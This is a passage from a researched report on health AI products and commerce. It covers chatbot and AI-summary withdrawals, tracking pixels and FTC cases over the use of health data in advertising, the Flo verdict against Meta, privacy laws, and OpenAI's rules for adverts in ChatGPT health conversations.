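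The founders had tried to restrict the product before closing it, building one mode for everyday emotional support and another that directed people in difficulty to outside help. Braidwood came to believe that no clear line separates the two groups of users, because some people do not recognise how ill they are and anyone's condition can change. He also thought language models were poor at detecting small signs that build up over time.

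Yara's finances make it harder to judge how much these concerns mattered. The company had raised less than $1 million, had a few thousand users, and ran out of money in July, four months before it closed. Braidwood says a venture capital fund was interested, but he could not pitch to it in good conscience. He also says the Illinois law made fundraising harder because investors would want proof that Yara could avoid liability. Safety concerns may therefore have contributed to the shortage of money. But Yara had no subscription income to lose, so its closure is weak evidence of what a profitable company would do.

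Shastri (2025) reports in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* that some other companies made a narrower change, blocking their apps for users in Illinois. A company that blocks users in one state is responding to the law there, and may still consider its product safe.

### Woebot

Woebot, a chatbot with a much larger audience, used scripted conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. It had reached 1.5 million people by October 2024, according to Woebot Health's *Provider Woebot For Adults Informational Booklet* (2024). In April 2025 the company told users it would retire the app on 30 June, HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported.

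Woebot Health's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, adds that the company was considering products based on large language models, but the FDA had not explained how developers should test them. The company kept nine people to work on a new product that would avoid FDA regulation. An FDA committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a page published by another mental health app, found no new guidance from the agency by late September 2026.

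Darcy's reason was cost, not safety, although Woebot had failed a public test years earlier. In December 2018 BBC News reported that it did not recognise a message describing child sexual abuse, and the company then restricted the app to adults. Two short trials suggest that Woebot helped people. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a randomised trial in which it reduced symptoms of depression more than a self-help e-book did after two weeks. In another trial, four weeks of Woebot worked about as well as group therapy led by a clinician. Withdrawing the app may have deprived some users of a useful tool, while many general chatbots with no comparable evidence remained available.

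FDA rules may explain only part of Woebot's closure. Woebot Health's *Payer Woebot for Adults Informational Booklet* (2024) offered the app to health plans for a monthly subscription while stating that the FDA had not cleared it. The company could evidently sell some version without authorisation, though it may have needed it to make stronger medical claims. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes the closure partly to a growing preference for generative chatbots, which would have made Woebot's scripted conversations harder to sell.

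Woebot Health was a private company, and its income from the app is not public. It had raised more than $114 million from venture capital investors, according to AI Fund's *Making mental health radically accessible*. It still closed its main product, so sunk costs do not always keep a product on sale.

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that Google generates and places at or near the top of its search results. More than 2 billion people see them each month, according to Rijo's *Explaining AI Overviews* (2026). In January 2026 the Guardian reported that some of these summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) explains that people with abnormal results could wrongly conclude that they were healthy.

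Google removed the summaries for two of these searches about a week after the first press reports, judging by the dates in eWEEK's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* (2026). Gizmodo (2026) checked both searches and found no summaries. But slightly different wording could still produce a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026).

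Google did not explain these removals. It said it does not comment on individual cases, acts when summaries lack context or break its policies, and focuses on broad improvements. The timing suggests the press reports prompted the removals, but it is unclear whether Google had received earlier complaints.

Google earns money from adverts on search pages, so removing the summaries for two searches probably cost it very little. Removing them from all health searches, which Google did not do, would have been a much bigger commercial decision. Seven months later, McPhee (2026), in *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers*, found that extensive AI summaries for health searches were taking visitors away from charities' websites.

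### What four cases can show

The table compares the four decisions. Three ended or suspended a whole product, while Google only restricted one.

| Product | Who decided | Time from first known warning | Revenue given up | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | NEDA, a non-profit | About seven months | No fees | Safety |
| Yara AI | The two founders | No reported incident on Yara | None yet, but a planned subscription | Safety |
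| Woebot | Woebot Health | About six and a half years after the BBC report | Not public | Cost and difficulty of regulation |
| AI Overviews for two searches | Google | About a week after press reports | Probably very little | None specific to these searches |

No operator in the table is known to have given up a large income for safety, so the cases cannot show how often a company would withdraw a profitable product. Withdrawal can be quick once someone decides on it, as when NEDA took Tessa offline within a day.

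Halting a product is often cheaper for a small or non-profit operator, which may have no revenue from it and few customers to compensate. But some start-ups depend entirely on one product, so the share of income that comes from the product would be a more useful guide than the operator's size.

Many withdrawals and restrictions never become public. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* notes that there is no mechanism for telling the public when these apps fail. A company can cancel a model after bad test results without telling anyone outside the company. A hospital can switch off a tool, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alerts, without the vendor announcing a problem. A company can also sell a product line, as IBM did with much of its health data business, without saying whether safety influenced the sale.

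Luke Whiting and a friend built a chatbot for entertainment and shut it down after some users wrote about self-harm or being close to homelessness, according to Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe*. Clarigent Health made an app that more than 80 schools in and around Cincinnati used to assess students' suicide risk. Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* reports that the company vacated its office and took down its website in early 2025, two months after the newspaper investigated it. The timing alone does not show whether publicity, money or doubts about the app led to the closure.

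Uneven news coverage can make it seem that revenue keeps faulty products on sale, even when large and small companies withdraw them at the same rate. Suppose 100 products from large companies and 100 from small ones develop serious faults, and half of each group are withdrawn. Reporters cover 40 of the large companies' products that stay on sale and 10 of those withdrawn. They cover five of the small companies' products that stay on sale and 10 of those withdrawn. Among the products covered, 20% of those from large companies were withdrawn, compared with 67% of those from small ones.

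This problem also affects the comparison with Watson for Oncology, Epic's sepsis model, nH Predict and ChatGPT Health, which attracted attention partly because large companies made them and they stayed in use after criticism. If other large companies quietly withdrew similar products, comparing these four with Tessa and Yara would exaggerate the effect of revenue.

### Records for a fair comparison

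A fair comparison would follow every product from its first serious warning and record whether the operator repaired, restricted or withdrew it. If more profitable products stayed in use longer than less profitable ones with similar faults, that would be better evidence of commercial influence than any list of known withdrawals and restrictions.

Researchers would need a register of products in use, including each version and the number of users. For every serious complaint, it would record when the complaint arrived, how severe the harm was, what the operator did and who decided. It would also include the product's revenue, what patients could use instead, and what happened to them after a product was halted. Companies could give the revenue figures confidentially to a regulator or an independent research body.

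Internal documents from the time of each decision would help to establish motives. Yara's might show whether the founders rejected a realistic funding offer because of safety concerns. Woebot's estimates of future sales and the cost of authorisation would help to separate the effect of regulation from that of weak demand.

Some of these records already exist for medical devices. The FDA collects reports of problems from manufacturers and users, and European manufacturers issue safety notices that national regulators publish. Ren and colleagues combined the American reports with notices from 18 European countries and found no matching report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. For about half of the recalls, then, researchers had no earlier public warning they could date. Manufacturers had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources. But a safety notice may announce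 the same correction that the FDA counts as a recall, and the study did not separate such notices from earlier warnings.

Ren and colleagues want a single system that brings these records together. It would still miss most chatbots unless it extended beyond medical devices. Products cancelled before release would be harder to include. Companies could register each product before testing it on patients, as researchers do with clinical trials, and later report whether they had launched or abandoned it. The register would also need to mark products that regulators had halted, for example by ordering a company to destroy models built from unlawfully obtained data, because a forced halt does not show what the company would have chosen.

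## How health data is used to target advertising

Health companies can also make money by using what they know about their users to target adverts. Most of the companies in the documented cases ran discount schemes, counselling services or period trackers, and did not sell health AI. The cases are still relevant to health AI because a medical chatbot or symptom checker can contain the same tracking code, and because advertising platforms use machine learning to choose audiences.

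### Targeted adverts, contextual adverts and data sales

A maker of glucose monitors might use contextual advertising, paying to appear beside an article about diabetes, where every reader sees the same advert. With targeted advertising, one of those readers might see the advert again the next day on a football site, because an advertising platform recorded their visit to the article.

In either case, the advertiser does not need to learn who the reader is. But when a company sells data, the buyer receives the records and can keep them, combine them with others or sell them on. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data* (2023), Joanne Kim asked 37 data brokers for information about people's mental health, and 11 were willing to sell it.

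A company can also share data without charging for it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that GoodRx, a company that offers discounts on medicines, let advertising platforms use its customers' data for their own research and to improve their advertising. GoodRx got better-targeted adverts in return. For the customers, the effect was similar to a sale, because other companies could use their data for purposes the customers had not chosen.

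### From a booking page to an advert

Suppose a woman with an irregular heartbeat books an appointment on a clinic's website. The clinic has installed a tracking pixel, a piece of code, to find out which of its adverts bring in patients. When she opens the booking page, the code makes her browser send an advertising platform the page's address, which might end in "heart-rhythm-clinic/book", and an identifier, such as a number stored in her browser.

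The clinic may also have set the pixel to send her email address in scrambled form. Outsiders cannot easily read the scrambled address, but the platform scrambles its own users' addresses in the same way and looks for a match. If it finds one, it can connect the visit to her account.

The platform then adds her to an audience, which is a list of people with something in common, such as having opened the booking page in the past 30 days. The clinic can pay to show everyone on the list a reminder, a practice called retargeting. The clinic can also ask the platform to find similar people. The platform then uses a model to rank its other users by how closely they resemble the people on the list. In a country where the platform has 200 million users, the closest 1% would be an audience of two million, most of whom have never visited the clinic's website.

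Finally, when someone in the audience opens an app, the platform sells the advertising space in an automatic auction. The winner usually depends on both the price each advertiser offers and how likely the person is to respond. The clinic pays for the advert but never receives a list of names. The platform keeps the data and can earn money from it again.

In this example, the platform can infer a diagnosis from the page address, even though nobody sent it one. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 adults have a heart rhythm disorder. If 10% of them open the booking page, along with 0.2% of everyone else, the page has 396 visitors, of whom 200 have the disorder. Guessing that a given visitor has the disorder would be right only about half the time, but an advertiser would reach about 25 times as many patients per advert as by advertising to all adults. Targeting can therefore be profitable even when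 it wrongly labels many students and worried relatives as patients.

In July 2025 the health information site Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle a case brought by California's attorney general, who alleged that it had given advertisers the titles of articles people read. Some titles suggested that the reader had already been diagnosed with a serious illness.

### How many hospital websites carry trackers

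*Widespread Third-Party Tracking On Hospital Websites* (Friedman, Merchant and colleagues, 2023) examined the home pages of 3,747 American hospitals and found that 98.6% transferred data to at least one other company. Google's parent company received data from 98.5% of the home pages, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, from 55.6%. These figures overstate the amount of health advertising, because a website can also contact Google to load a map or count visitors, and a visit to a home page reveals little about anyone's health.

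In 2022, reporters at the news site The Markup tested the websites of 100 leading American hospitals for *Facebook Is Receiving Sensitive Medical Information from Hospital Websites*. On 33 of them, Meta's tracking pixel sent the company data when someone clicked to schedule an appointment. At one hospital in Cleveland, the data included the doctor's name and the search term used to find the doctor, "pregnancy termination". Several hospitals removed the pixel after the reporters contacted them, so the share is probably lower today.

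Patients often can't find out where their data goes. In a 2024 study in JAMA Network Open, McCoy and colleagues checked 100 hospital websites and found that 96 sent visitors' information to other companies. They found a privacy policy for only 71, and only 40 of those policies named the companies that received the data.

### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

HIPAA does not cover most consumer apps, so the FTC has relied on its power to stop companies from deceiving customers. It has also used the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires companies outside HIPAA that hold personal health records to tell people about unauthorised disclosures. Between February 2023 and April 2024, the FTC announced settlements with four companies that had made promises about privacy.

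| Company | What it shared, according to the FTC | What it had told users | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodRx, medicine discounts | Medicines and health conditions | It would never share health information with advertisers | $1.5m penalty |
| BetterHelp, online counselling | Email addresses and answers to a health questionnaire | It would use health data only for limited purposes, such as counselling | $7.8m for refunds |
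| Premom, ovulation tracking | Health data, precise location and device identifiers | It collected "nonidentifiable information" to analyse use of the app | $100,000 federal penalty |
| Cerebral, online mental health care | Medical and prescription histories and insurance details | It would share only non-personal or aggregate information through pixels | $2m penalty, plus nearly $5.1m in refunds over its cancellation practices |

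According to the FTC, in August 2019 GoodRx compiled lists of people who had bought particular medicines, such as those for heart disease, and uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook. Facebook matched these to its users' profiles, and GoodRx then showed the matched users adverts related to their health. GoodRx also displayed a seal suggesting that it complied with HIPAA.

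The FTC alleged that BetterHelp also looked for new customers by giving Facebook the email addresses of people who had previously been in therapy and asking it to find similar people. Adverts aimed at those similar people helped bring in tens of thousands of paying users.

According to the FTC, Premom falsely claimed that its data could not identify anyone, when other companies could trace the data back to real people. Users would have had to buy a new device to change some of the device identifiers it shared. Its owner, Easy Healthcare, also sent data to companies in China without adequately encrypting it. CBS News' *Settlement reached after fertility app Premom shared user health data* reports a total settlement of $200,000, which includes payments to two states and the District of Columbia.

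Cerebral shared the data of nearly 3.2 million people with companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok, Healthcare Dive reports. Its promise about tracking pixels was in a privacy policy that was once more than seven single-spaced pages long, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Bans Health Information for Advertising* (2024). The FTC set a $10 million penalty but suspended all but $2 million because Cerebral could not afford the rest.

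All four cases were settled, so no court tested the allegations, and GoodRx admitted no wrongdoing. But the allegations are specific, and investigators can examine the technical records that tracking code leaves. The cases are better evidence of a commercial motive than most of what is public about flawed models, because the purpose of using the data was to win customers, whereas a commercial motive is only a possible explanation for the flaws in a model.

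The payments were small. More than 55 million people had used GoodRx since January 2017, so its penalty was less than three cents per user. BetterHelp charged $60 to $90 a week. If 20,000 of its new users had each paid $60 a week for ten weeks, BetterHelp would have received $12 million, more than it had to refund.

The restrictions on future conduct probably cost the companies more. GoodRx may never again share health data with other companies for advertising. The Markup's *The FTC Is Taking on Telehealth's Data Sharing Problem Starting with GoodRx* (2023) reports that in earlier cases the FTC had let companies continue if they explained the practice clearly and obtained consent. The FTC imposed similar bans on BetterHelp and Premom, and a ban with some exceptions on Cerebral. These orders bind only the companies that signed them, so a competitor could continue the practice until the FTC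 or a state acted.

### The verdict against Meta over the Flo app

The FTC acted against the companies that sent the data, and in August 2025 a California jury found against Meta, which received it. Between November 2016 and February 2019, Flo, an app that predicts periods and ovulation, included a package of Meta's code that developers use to measure how people use their apps and to improve their advertising.

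The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) describes how the Flo app sent users' health data to Meta. New users had to complete a survey, beginning with what they wanted from the app. When a woman chose "I want to get pregnant" and tapped "Next", Flo's code recorded an event called R_CHOOSE_GOAL with the value GET_PREGNANT. It then triggered Meta's code, which sent the event to Meta's servers along with identifiers for her device. Meta could use these identifiers to find her Facebook profile, and its code collected them whether or not she had one.

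When Flo's survey asked for the date of a woman's last period, Meta learned only whether she knew the date. After the survey, Flo used the date to calculate where she was in her cycle and displayed the result, which Meta's code also sent to Meta. This data could include the day of her cycle and a label such as "pregnancy".

The National Law Review reports that Meta argued it never intended to collect health details and had told developers not to send them. Flo did choose the event names and decide when to record them, which gives the argument some force, but Meta wrote the code that sent the data and, according to expert testimony, wanted the identifiers for advertising. After about three hours, the jury unanimously found that Meta had intentionally eavesdropped on or recorded confidential communications without the women's consent, in breach of a California privacy law. The jury did not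 have to decide whether any advert had harmed the women.

Flo stopped sharing the data in early 2019 and settled with the FTC in 2021, according to MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*. That settlement required Flo to notify users and get their permission before sharing health data again. In the later lawsuit, Google and the analytics company Flurry settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it. These settlements total $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by the users' lawyers at Labaton Keller Sucharow. The judge said in October 2026 that he would give final approval, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

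Meta could have to pay far more. In September 2025, the judge refused its requests to overturn the verdict. Later that month, he signalled support for the users' plan for calculating damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). Meta told investors in its first-quarter 2026 report that the users want $5,000 each and that there may be up to about 1.6 million of them, which would come to up to about $8 billion. *Meta’s litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) gave a lower figure in August. The users' lawyers have proposed paying only those who submit claims, and if one in ten did so, the bill would be about $800 million.

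Other suits could extend the same reasoning to hospitals. In November 2026 a judge allowed four groups of Facebook users to sue Meta together over trackers on healthcare providers' websites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*. But Meta's report lists two other suits over its tracking tools in which judges refused to let users sue as a group, although the plaintiffs in one have appealed.

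### What the law allows

Hospitals have to follow HIPAA, but it is disputed whether a visit to a public web page counts as health information under that law. In December 2022 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance indicating that HIPAA could apply when a tracker linked a visitor's internet address to a page about a particular condition or doctor. The American Hospital Association sued, and in June 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down that part of the guidance. He reasoned that such a visit does not reveal whether the visitor is a patient, since a student might read the same page for an essay. The department appealed in August 2024 but dropped the appeal days later.

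The judge was right that a single visit proves little, as the heart clinic example shows, but advertisers don't need certainty about individuals. The rest of the guidance remains in place, including the part on patient portals that require a login. HIPAA probably doesn't cover the visit that the woman with the irregular heartbeat made to the clinic's public page. It is more likely to apply once she enters her name and the reason for her appointment.

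Some states have gone further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future health, including what a company infers from other data. A company needs consent to collect more of this information than it needs to provide the service the person requested, and separate consent to share it. It needs a signed authorisation to sell the data, which expires after a year. The act also bans companies from using a virtual boundary around a health facility to track visitors or send them adverts.

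Washington's act applies to companies of any size, and individuals can sue under it. It exempts data that HIPAA protects. If HIPAA does not cover a visit to a clinic's public page, as the Texas ruling suggests, the state law may apply instead.

Nevada has a similar law, but only the state can enforce it. Since July 2025, Virginia has required consent before a business obtains or shares reproductive or sexual health information. Maryland's privacy law, in force since October 2025, bans the sale of health and other sensitive data, even with consent. New York's legislature passed a strict health privacy bill, but the governor vetoed it in December 2025. A company that operates nationally must either follow the strictest of these laws everywhere or treat users differently by state.

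Advertising platforms also set their own limits. Google's *Restricted drug terms in personalized advertising* bars companies that promote prescription medicines from uploading customer lists or asking Google to find people similar to those customers, the methods that GoodRx and BetterHelp used on Facebook. Drug advertisers may still choose from audiences that Google has defined, such as people of a certain age or with certain interests. Google says it automatically excludes sensitive signals from these audiences, but outsiders would find this hard to check. Age and location can also partly indicate health. Heart disease, for example, is much more common among older people.

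Google's limits on personalised health advertising mostly protect patients rather than doctors. Its *Update to the Personalized advertising policy (May 2025)* (2025) exempts content for health professionals from the restrictions on health and drug terms. In the United States, Canada and New Zealand, drug companies can apply for certification to target professionals with personalised adverts. Because these rules are company policy rather than law, Google can change them at any time.

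### When regulators order a company to destroy a model

A fine takes some of the money a company has earned from data, while an algorithm deletion order requires the company to destroy what it built with that data. The best-known health case involved WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-management app to children as young as eight. Children used it to record their weight, food and exercise.

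American law requires companies to notify parents and obtain their consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. The FTC's case against Kurbo concerned consent rather than advertising. The FTC alleged that Kurbo's sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were at least 13. Hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, and Kurbo let them continue. The FTC also alleged that Kurbo kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked the company to delete it.

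In March 2022 the companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data they had collected unlawfully, and destroy any models or algorithms developed wholly or partly from it. The fine was about 0.1% of WW's 2021 revenue of roughly $1.2 billion. The FTC did not identify any particular model in its announcement, so the order's full cost to WW is unknown.

For a company with an expensive model, a deletion order could matter much more than the fine. In the earlier example, the $80 million a company had already spent on training did not affect its decision to keep selling a flawed model. A deletion order would force the company to pay for training again or give up the product. If replacing the model cost $80 million, a 5% chance of such an order would have an expected cost of $4 million, more than twice what WW paid. The expected cost would be lower if the model's future profits were worth less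 than $80 million, because the company would then drop the product rather than replace the model.

This penalty gives companies a strong reason to check where their training data came from and to keep doubtful data out of valuable models. But it depends on how a company obtained its data, regardless of whether the model helps or harms patients. Patients could lose a useful model because of a faulty consent form, while a dangerous model trained on lawful data would be unaffected. It may also be hard to tell which models learned from particular records, especially if developers have used one model's outputs to train another.

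The FTC has ordered other companies to delete models, including the photo app Everalbum in 2021 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, both over facial recognition. It has been less strict about advertising. GoodRx and BetterHelp had to tell the platforms they had shared data with to delete it, but the FTC's announcements do not mention any models the platforms may have improved with that data.

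### What health advertising does to care

Health adverts can reveal a person's condition to others, such as a partner who sees an advert for fertility treatment on a shared tablet. People who fear this may avoid looking up symptoms or give an app false answers, which would make its advice worse. The FTC's cases and the Flo verdict establish that companies disclosed sensitive data, but not how often the disclosures led to embarrassment, discrimination or missed care. The judge in the Flo case considered the loss of control over private information an injury in itself.

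Adverts can also change what doctors prescribe, for better and worse. Kravitz and colleagues tested this in *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants* (2005) by sending actors on 298 visits to 152 American doctors. Some actors described major depression, which antidepressants often help. Others described adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to stress for which the case for drugs is weak. The actors asked for a brand they had seen advertised on television, for medicine in general, or for nothing.

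| What the actor asked for | Prescribed an antidepressant for major depression | Prescribed an antidepressant for adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| An advertised brand | 53% | 55% |
| Medicine in general | 76% | 39% |
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |

Actors who described major depression were more likely to receive acceptable initial care if they asked for medicine. Such care could be a prescription, a referral or an early follow-up visit. It was given to 56% of those who asked for nothing, 90% of those who named a brand and 98% of those who asked for medicine in general. But naming a brand also made doctors more than five times as likely to prescribe a drug for adjustment disorder than asking for nothing did.

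Economists have found similar benefits outside the laboratory. For *Ask Your Doctor?* (2019), Michael Sinkinson and Amanda Starc studied television adverts for statins, which lower cholesterol. To measure the adverts' effect, they used the fact that political campaigns buy up advertising time before elections, displacing drug adverts in some places more than others. A 10% increase in a company's own adverts raised its revenue by 0.76%, mostly by bringing in new patients. A 10% increase in all statin adverts raised revenue from unadvertised statins by 0.2%. Some people evidently saw an advert, went to the doctor and were prescribed a different drug. For patients at high risk of a heart attack, that would usually be a good result.

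In *Promoting Wellness or Waste?* (2022), Bradley Shapiro used insurance claims and employers' records to study the effects of antidepressant adverts. More advertising led to more new prescriptions and fewer days off work. Shapiro estimated that the extra work was worth far more than the extra treatment cost. Attendance at work is a rough measure of recovery, but it reflects clinical benefit better than the number of prescriptions does.

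The results look worse for treatments that fewer people need. Layton and colleagues (2017) studied television adverts for testosterone, which companies promoted to older men for tiredness and low sex drive although the benefits were uncertain. Each additional advert per household was associated with a 0.7% rise in the rate at which men started treatment, and a 0.8% rise in the rate at which they started without a recent blood test. Drug companies also have reason to spend more on advertising drugs that doctors would not choose unprompted. Patel and colleagues (2023) found that independent assessors had rated 53 of 73 drugs heavily advertised on American television (73%) as offering little added benefit over existing treatments, although a drug with a low rating may still suit some patients.

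None of these studies tested adverts targeted using health data, and targeting could increase either the benefits or the harms. It could show statin adverts only to people at high risk. It could also reach people who are anxious about their health and easy to persuade. Platforms generally select people who are likely to click or buy, whether or not they are likely to benefit.

Whom an advert can help depends partly on how it is targeted. GoodRx's 2019 adverts went to people who had already bought medicine, so the adverts could save them money or keep them on treatment but could not lead to a first diagnosis. BetterHelp broke a promise to its existing clients in order to find similar people, a method better suited to reaching those who needed help and had none. Some of the tens of thousands who signed up through these adverts probably benefited from counselling, though the FTC did not investigate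 how they fared.

Online adverts can improve health without using anyone's medical history. In late 2020 Breza and colleagues paid for Facebook adverts in which doctors and nurses urged people to stay at home over Thanksgiving and Christmas, to slow the spread of COVID-19. They showed the adverts in randomly chosen postcode areas, and infections after the holidays were 3.5% lower there. This approach suits a message meant for everyone, but nearly all the adverts for a rare disease treatment would go to people who don't have the disease. A company could instead advertise the treatment beside articles about the disease, and reach many of the patients it would reach by using medical histories, without keeping a record of who they are.

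## Advertising in chatbots that answer health questions

Users often tell a chatbot more about their health than a visit to a web page could reveal, such as how long a symptom has lasted and what they have already tried. A chatbot company can therefore match adverts to health needs using only the current conversation. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and was selling them in more than 40 countries by the end of August. The adverts appear for adults on the free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month at launch. OpenAI publishes its advertising rules with a list of changes, so ChatGPT is the easiest case to follow.

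### How ChatGPT chooses an advert

When a company wants to advertise knee braces, for example, OpenAI first checks that the company is a legitimate business, and may ask a medical advertiser for proof of its licence. It then reviews the advert and the page it links to. According to OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), software does most of this work and refers some decisions to people.

When someone asks ChatGPT about knee braces, one system writes the answer while another looks for an advert. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, to find adverts that might match. A language model also reads the conversation and suggests adverts. OpenAI's placement rules then determine whether an advert can appear in the conversation.

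*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how OpenAI chooses between qualifying adverts as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a common form of this auction, the platform multiplies each bid by the chance of a click. Suppose one company bids $6 a click and 2% of viewers are likely to click its advert, while another bids $3 with a likely click rate of 5%. The bids are worth 12 cents and 15 cents per viewer, so the lower bidder wins. It pays $2.40 a click, just enough to match its rival's 12 cents per viewer. OpenAI may weigh relevance differently, but any such auction rewards adverts that fit the conversation closely.

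The winning advert appears below the answer, labelled as sponsored. OpenAI then counts views and clicks to measure how well the advert worked.

These adverts are contextual unless OpenAI also uses a user's past chats, earlier responses to adverts, or memories (notes ChatGPT keeps about the user). Users can switch this personalisation off. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reports that OpenAI asks users to opt in before personalising adverts. However, OpenAI said in its February announcement that the American test included past chats from the start, so the default may vary by country.

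### What advertisers learn

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks. They do not receive chats, memories, names or email addresses, though they can read any message a user sends them through an advert. OpenAI keeps the conversations and can use them to select later adverts.

An advertiser can still learn something about a user's health from a click. Suppose a clinic aims one advert at conversations about hearing loss and gives it a separate link. Anyone who arrives through that link has probably been asking about hearing loss, and the clinic learns their name if they book a test. Search adverts allow the same inference. OpenAI said at launch that it would guard against very narrow targeting, and doing so would make such inferences less reliable.

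Advertisers also send data to OpenAI. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes two tools as important for measuring and improving adverts: its tracking pixel and its Conversions API, which lets an advertiser's own computers report sales or bookings. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's privacy policy of 30 April was the first to state explicitly that the company receives purchase data from advertisers. In the same policy, OpenAI says it shares some user information with outside marketing partners to target adverts. Its promise to keep chats from advertisers therefore doesn't mean that all user data stays within the company.

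For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), researchers entered prompts such as "pregnancy test near me" into chatbots and recorded the data the chatbots sent over the internet. They found that fifteen chatbots shared conversation addresses or identifiers with outside advertising, analytics or social media services. An address can help connect a person with a particular chat, though it does not necessarily let the recipient read the chat.

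### How OpenAI's health rules changed

When the test began, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that adverts could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The company has since revised its rules several times.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI publishes its first full advertising policy |
| April | Medical advice no longer blocks adverts by default, but sensitive conversations still do |
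| July | OpenAI clarifies which health advertisers it may approve, and in which countries |
| September | OpenAI clarifies its right to refuse adverts that conflict with its principles, business interests or competitive position |
| November | OpenAI gives more detail on which conversations can carry adverts |

OpenAI has separate rules for which conversations can carry adverts and who may buy them. The April change affected the rules on conversations, and it mattered to advertisers. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* quotes an advertising executive who said finance clients were cautious but health care brands were looking for ways to take part.

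The policy now lists nine kinds of health advertising that OpenAI may approve in the United States:

- hospitals and urgent care centres
- health insurers
- dentists
- eye care, including products such as glasses
- medical tests
- medical devices, wearables and apps sold to consumers
- supplements
- cosmetic procedures that are only minimally invasive
- campaigns to raise awareness of a disease

OpenAI's list of permitted medical adverts does not include prescription medicines or psychotherapy. The company also rejects adverts for experimental treatments, high-risk procedures and products that exploit people's distress, and generally prohibits medical adverts outside the United States.

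Some marketers learned about the July change before it appeared in the public rules. In *AI Advertising is Coming to Healthcare*, a 16 July blog post for the health data company IQVIA, Horst (2026) wrote that an advertising partner had OpenAI guidance on the new categories that was not yet public.

Users could easily miss these changes. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, OpenAI updated its February announcement three times without correcting the original statement about health topics. Anyone who relied on that page in August would have believed the broader ban still applied.

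### Three conversations under the November rules

The 20 November version bars adverts from conversations about "a sensitive health condition involving a user, their family member, or a close friend". It also bars them when a specific person is in significant mental distress. OpenAI considers whether the sensitive matter is central to the conversation, so a passing mention does not necessarily rule out an advert.

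If a user asks which type of knee brace is best for hiking, an approved American company could advertise below the answer, because the question doesn't disclose anyone's health condition and consumer medical devices are an eligible ad category. If the user adds that they tore a ligament last week, whether an ad can appear depends on whether OpenAI treats the injury as sensitive.

If a user says they have breast cancer and asks what to eat during chemotherapy, the rules clearly bar adverts, because the condition is the user's own and central to the question. A separate rule on personal vulnerability also covers serious illness. Both rules depend on the content of the conversation rather than the product advertised, so they exclude adverts for meal kits as well as cancer clinics. The outcome would be less certain if the user asked for a dinner recipe and mentioned the cancer only in passing.

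The health rule may not cover a question about a friend's insomnia, because it applies to close friends but does not define a close friend or a sensitive condition. A few bad nights before an exam might not count as sensitive, but months of insomnia with depression probably would. If the person were a colleague, only signs of serious distress would clearly bring the conversation under the rule. The uncertainty matters commercially because sleep trackers and supplements are both in eligible advertising categories.

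The word "sensitive" may matter most in cases like insomnia. In October, OpenAI's help page said adverts could not appear near "personal health", which would seem to cover a friend's sleep problem. OpenAI describes the November revision as a clarification, so its systems may have worked the same way before and after.

However the policy is worded, keeping adverts out of sensitive conversations depends on how accurately the software classifies them. In July, OpenAI said that more than 300 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. If 50 million of them each had one sensitive conversation on a plan with adverts, and the software missed 1% of those conversations, it would treat 500,000 sensitive conversations a week as suitable for adverts. The policy says mistakes will happen and describes monitoring and user reports to catch them, but it gives no error rate.

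The placement rules also may not stop health conversations from influencing later adverts. Someone who discusses cancer on Monday would see no advert in that conversation, but might see one on Tuesday when asking about holidays. If personalisation is on, past chats can inform Tuesday's advert, and the help page lists no exception for those about health. OpenAI says it uses only "select signals" from past activity, and these may exclude illness.

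### What SE Ranking's test found

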